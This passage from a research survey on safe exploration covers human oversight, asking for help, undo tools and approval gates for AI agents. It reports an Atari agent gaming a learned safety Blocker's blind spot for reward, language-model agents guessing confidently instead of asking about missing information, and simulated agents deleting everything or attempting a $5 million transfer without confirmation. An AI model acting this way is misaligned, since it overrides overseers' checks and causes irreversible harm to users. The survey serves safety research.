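That is good evidence that undo is valuable, but undo is built into the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether a real agent could take back a step over a real cliff. The rollback also goes back only one step, which is too little if harm becomes visible late. If a robot is already rolling too fast to stop before a lift shaft, returning it to the moment just before it falls in doesn't help.

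### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human help in three Atari video games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for proposing it. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, took over and acted as a safety filter for the rest of training.

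Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. It still died in Road Runner, but the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

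In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level and collect more points. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger. Deaths then rose almost to the level without oversight. Pursuing reward had led the agent to situations the Blocker misjudged, so the Blocker made errors far more often than a test on ordinary play would have suggested.

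Saunders and colleagues also estimated the labour:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed as examples.

In Pong, a person had to supervise the agent for a little over four hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and an average of one attempt every 166 observations. If the agent had already learned elsewhere to avoid most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would have been an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise with this method, because the person has to wait longer for each example. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the estimated time was at least a year.

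The agent still needed the Blocker afterwards. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3 as its network continued to change. An ordinary neural network can forget in this way, but the agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorem cannot, because it keeps an exact record of every answer.

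A person could see every catastrophe in these games coming and avert it at the last moment, so the experiment didn't test Cohen and Hutter's worry that a person might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions. To save the person's time, *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to decide when to intervene in a robot's training and when to return control, though a human can still take over.

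### Learning when to ask an expert

An agent that asks for help doesn't need someone watching every step, but it must recognise when it needs help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut (2025), tested this ability in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. Each "novice" agent had mastered an easier set of tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones with an expert program available. The novice had never worked with the expert, so without the expert's help, the researchers had to choose a rule for when the novice should ask. They did this by simulating the pair, with a deliberately weakened copy of the novice in the novice's role and the real novice in the expert's.

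They compared 23 methods, scoring each by the reward earned minus a penalty for using the expert, over a range of penalties. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. In several of them, asking at random with a probability tuned in advance beat more sophisticated rules. The Mentee experiment lacked this comparison, which suggests that access to an expert can account for much of an agent's success even if its rule for asking is poor.

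To detect unfamiliar situations, the researchers used Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to place familiar states close to a central point and treats states far from that point as new. Simple confidence scores, such as the gap in probability between the novice's two most likely actions, did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments. Performance rose substantially in 10 environments when the researchers trained a rule directly on the test tasks with the expert present. A real designer couldn't do this, but it shows that better rules existed.

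These results are evidence against the idea that a standard detector already provides what Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes. They don't test the theorem directly, because Deep SVDD measures distance from a single centre and doesn't record the mentor's answers.

The scores also measure average reward rather than catastrophes, which favors agents that ask for help at random. Suppose a robot must pass 20 forks, each with one safe door and one harmful one. If it asks for help at each fork with probability one half and otherwise guesses, it chooses correctly 75% of the time, but its chance of getting through all 20 unharmed is 0.3%.

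Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, used a language model as the helper. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake, a grid with holes, and earned 1 point if it reached the goal. They measured the agent's uncertainty by running its network 100 times with random parts switched off and checking how spread out its choices were, within and across runs. When the uncertainty was above a set threshold, the agent asked the language model what to do.

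On maps of the size it had trained on, the agent asked for help on up to 59% of steps and gained almost nothing. On smaller maps, where it almost never reached the goal alone, it asked on every step. The detector flagged these maps as unfamiliar but did not identify which steps on them were dangerous. Because the agent always asked, its reward depended on the language model that helped it. With the two largest models, the average reward was about 0.95 on the smallest maps and 0.58 to 0.68 on maps one size below those used in training. With three medium-sized models it never exceeded 0.07, although each request listed the neighbouring squares and showed which were holes. The mentor in Monteiro and colleagues' experiment was always available but often wrong, a case that the safety theorems exclude.

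### Whether language-model agents notice what they don't know

Language-model agents, which write code, send messages and operate other software, face the same problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and altered each so that three to five essential pieces of information were missing, vague or contradictory. The agent could recover each piece by asking a simulated human the right question. The models tested date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

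The best agent on the database tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, solved 91% of them when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for missing information. It asked questions about 61% of the gaps. On the software tasks, no agent asked about more than roughly 36% of the gaps, and the best success rate was 9%. The agents usually filled a gap with a confident guess. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

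A wrong guess in these tasks causes a failed test and no lasting damage. An agent counted as successful if any one of three attempts succeeded, but later attempts would not help if the first failure were permanent. The agents also discovered most gaps only after starting work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. Exploring first is a good strategy when it is harmless, but in the two-door world an agent can explore only by going through a door.

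### What an undo command restores

Software seems to be the best case for recoverability, since computers can save and restore their state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the text it is working from) and the outside world. A designer can always restore an earlier version of the context, but whether they can restore the outside world depends on the action the agent took.

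Several tools restore only the agent's own state. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's whole long-term memory at every change, so a user can restore any earlier version, but it doesn't reverse the agent's effects on outside services. The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) can request a return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. Combining a reset with memory in this way solves the two-door problem, provided that the environment actually returns to its earlier state. Rollback tools are still rare. Of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any form of rollback, and few of those could undo effects outside the agent.

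Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to put it back, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. They then tested common undo methods:

- **Files.** An agent edited a file, and a colleague later edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, the merge procedure stopped and left the file alone.
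- **Databases.** An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, and also destroyed the new row.
- **Browsers.** Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These cases were chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. But they do show how a shared computer system differs from the theory. In an episodic MDP, a reset returns the whole world to its starting state, and nothing that happened in the meantime is worth keeping. In a shared system, a reset can irreversibly erase other people's work, and a check that compares the system only with its original state would count that as a success.

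*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. When the system can't restore the earlier state exactly, it relies on compensation. For example, it can send a cancellation after a mistaken notification. This is closer to recovering value, as in Leike and colleagues' definition, than to recovering a position. The system marks steps that can't be compensated for, such as a completed payment, as permanent so that the user doesn't expect the undo button to work.

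Developers can also contain an agent's errors by running it in a sealed test environment that they can discard afterwards. But if the agent found a way to reach outside systems, discarding the environment wouldn't undo its effects on them.

### Approval before irreversible actions

If an error can't be undone, the agent has to stop before making it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes simulated cases in which agents didn't stop. In one, the instructions escalated from archiving selected items to deleting everything, and an agent using Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. In another, an agent tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A test based only on outcomes would have counted the second agent as safe. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often agents fail.

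A designer can instead decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. This combines prior knowledge, as labels for each kind of action, with a mentor who answers before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from no effect up to irreversible, and applied a rule that requires approval for the top three. They worked out where the rule would have interrupted 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

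In 29 of these runs, a successful attack by a malicious third party could be traced to a particular action. The rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguishes only reading from writing. The entire difference arose because the rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of information. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about 22% of the agent's actions, only slightly more often than the simpler rule. The recordings can't show whether people would have responded correctly to the requests for approval.

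The 22% rate is also unlikely to fall with experience. Unlike the agents in the mentor theorems, a fixed approval rule does not change in response to the answers, so the number of requests grows in proportion to the work. With a fixed rule, the agent doesn't have to detect unfamiliar situations, but the number of queries is no longer sublinear, which is the property that made the theorems interesting.

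The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 labels with the help of an AI system, and the approved rating matched the original in only 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the new rating was more cautious. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count possible observation by outsiders, which is a question about what harm means, not how the tool works.

People also disagree about when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged 156 proposed actions, including pairs that differed only in whether the action could be undone, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Their agreement on whether the agent should act without asking was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The theorems assume a single mentor with a definite policy, so an agent that learned one student's standard perfectly would still sometimes act without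 permission when another student would have wanted it to ask.

When no one is available to approve an action, the agent can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), one set of instructions tells language-model agents to quit if they can't rule out negative consequences for any of their possible next actions, but to carry on if they can safely gather more information first. Quitting resembles the option to abstain in Liaw and Plaut's model, and it assumes that stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe before an agent has sent a message or made a payment, but it may not be halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, when the old copy is already incomplete and the new one doesn't work yet.
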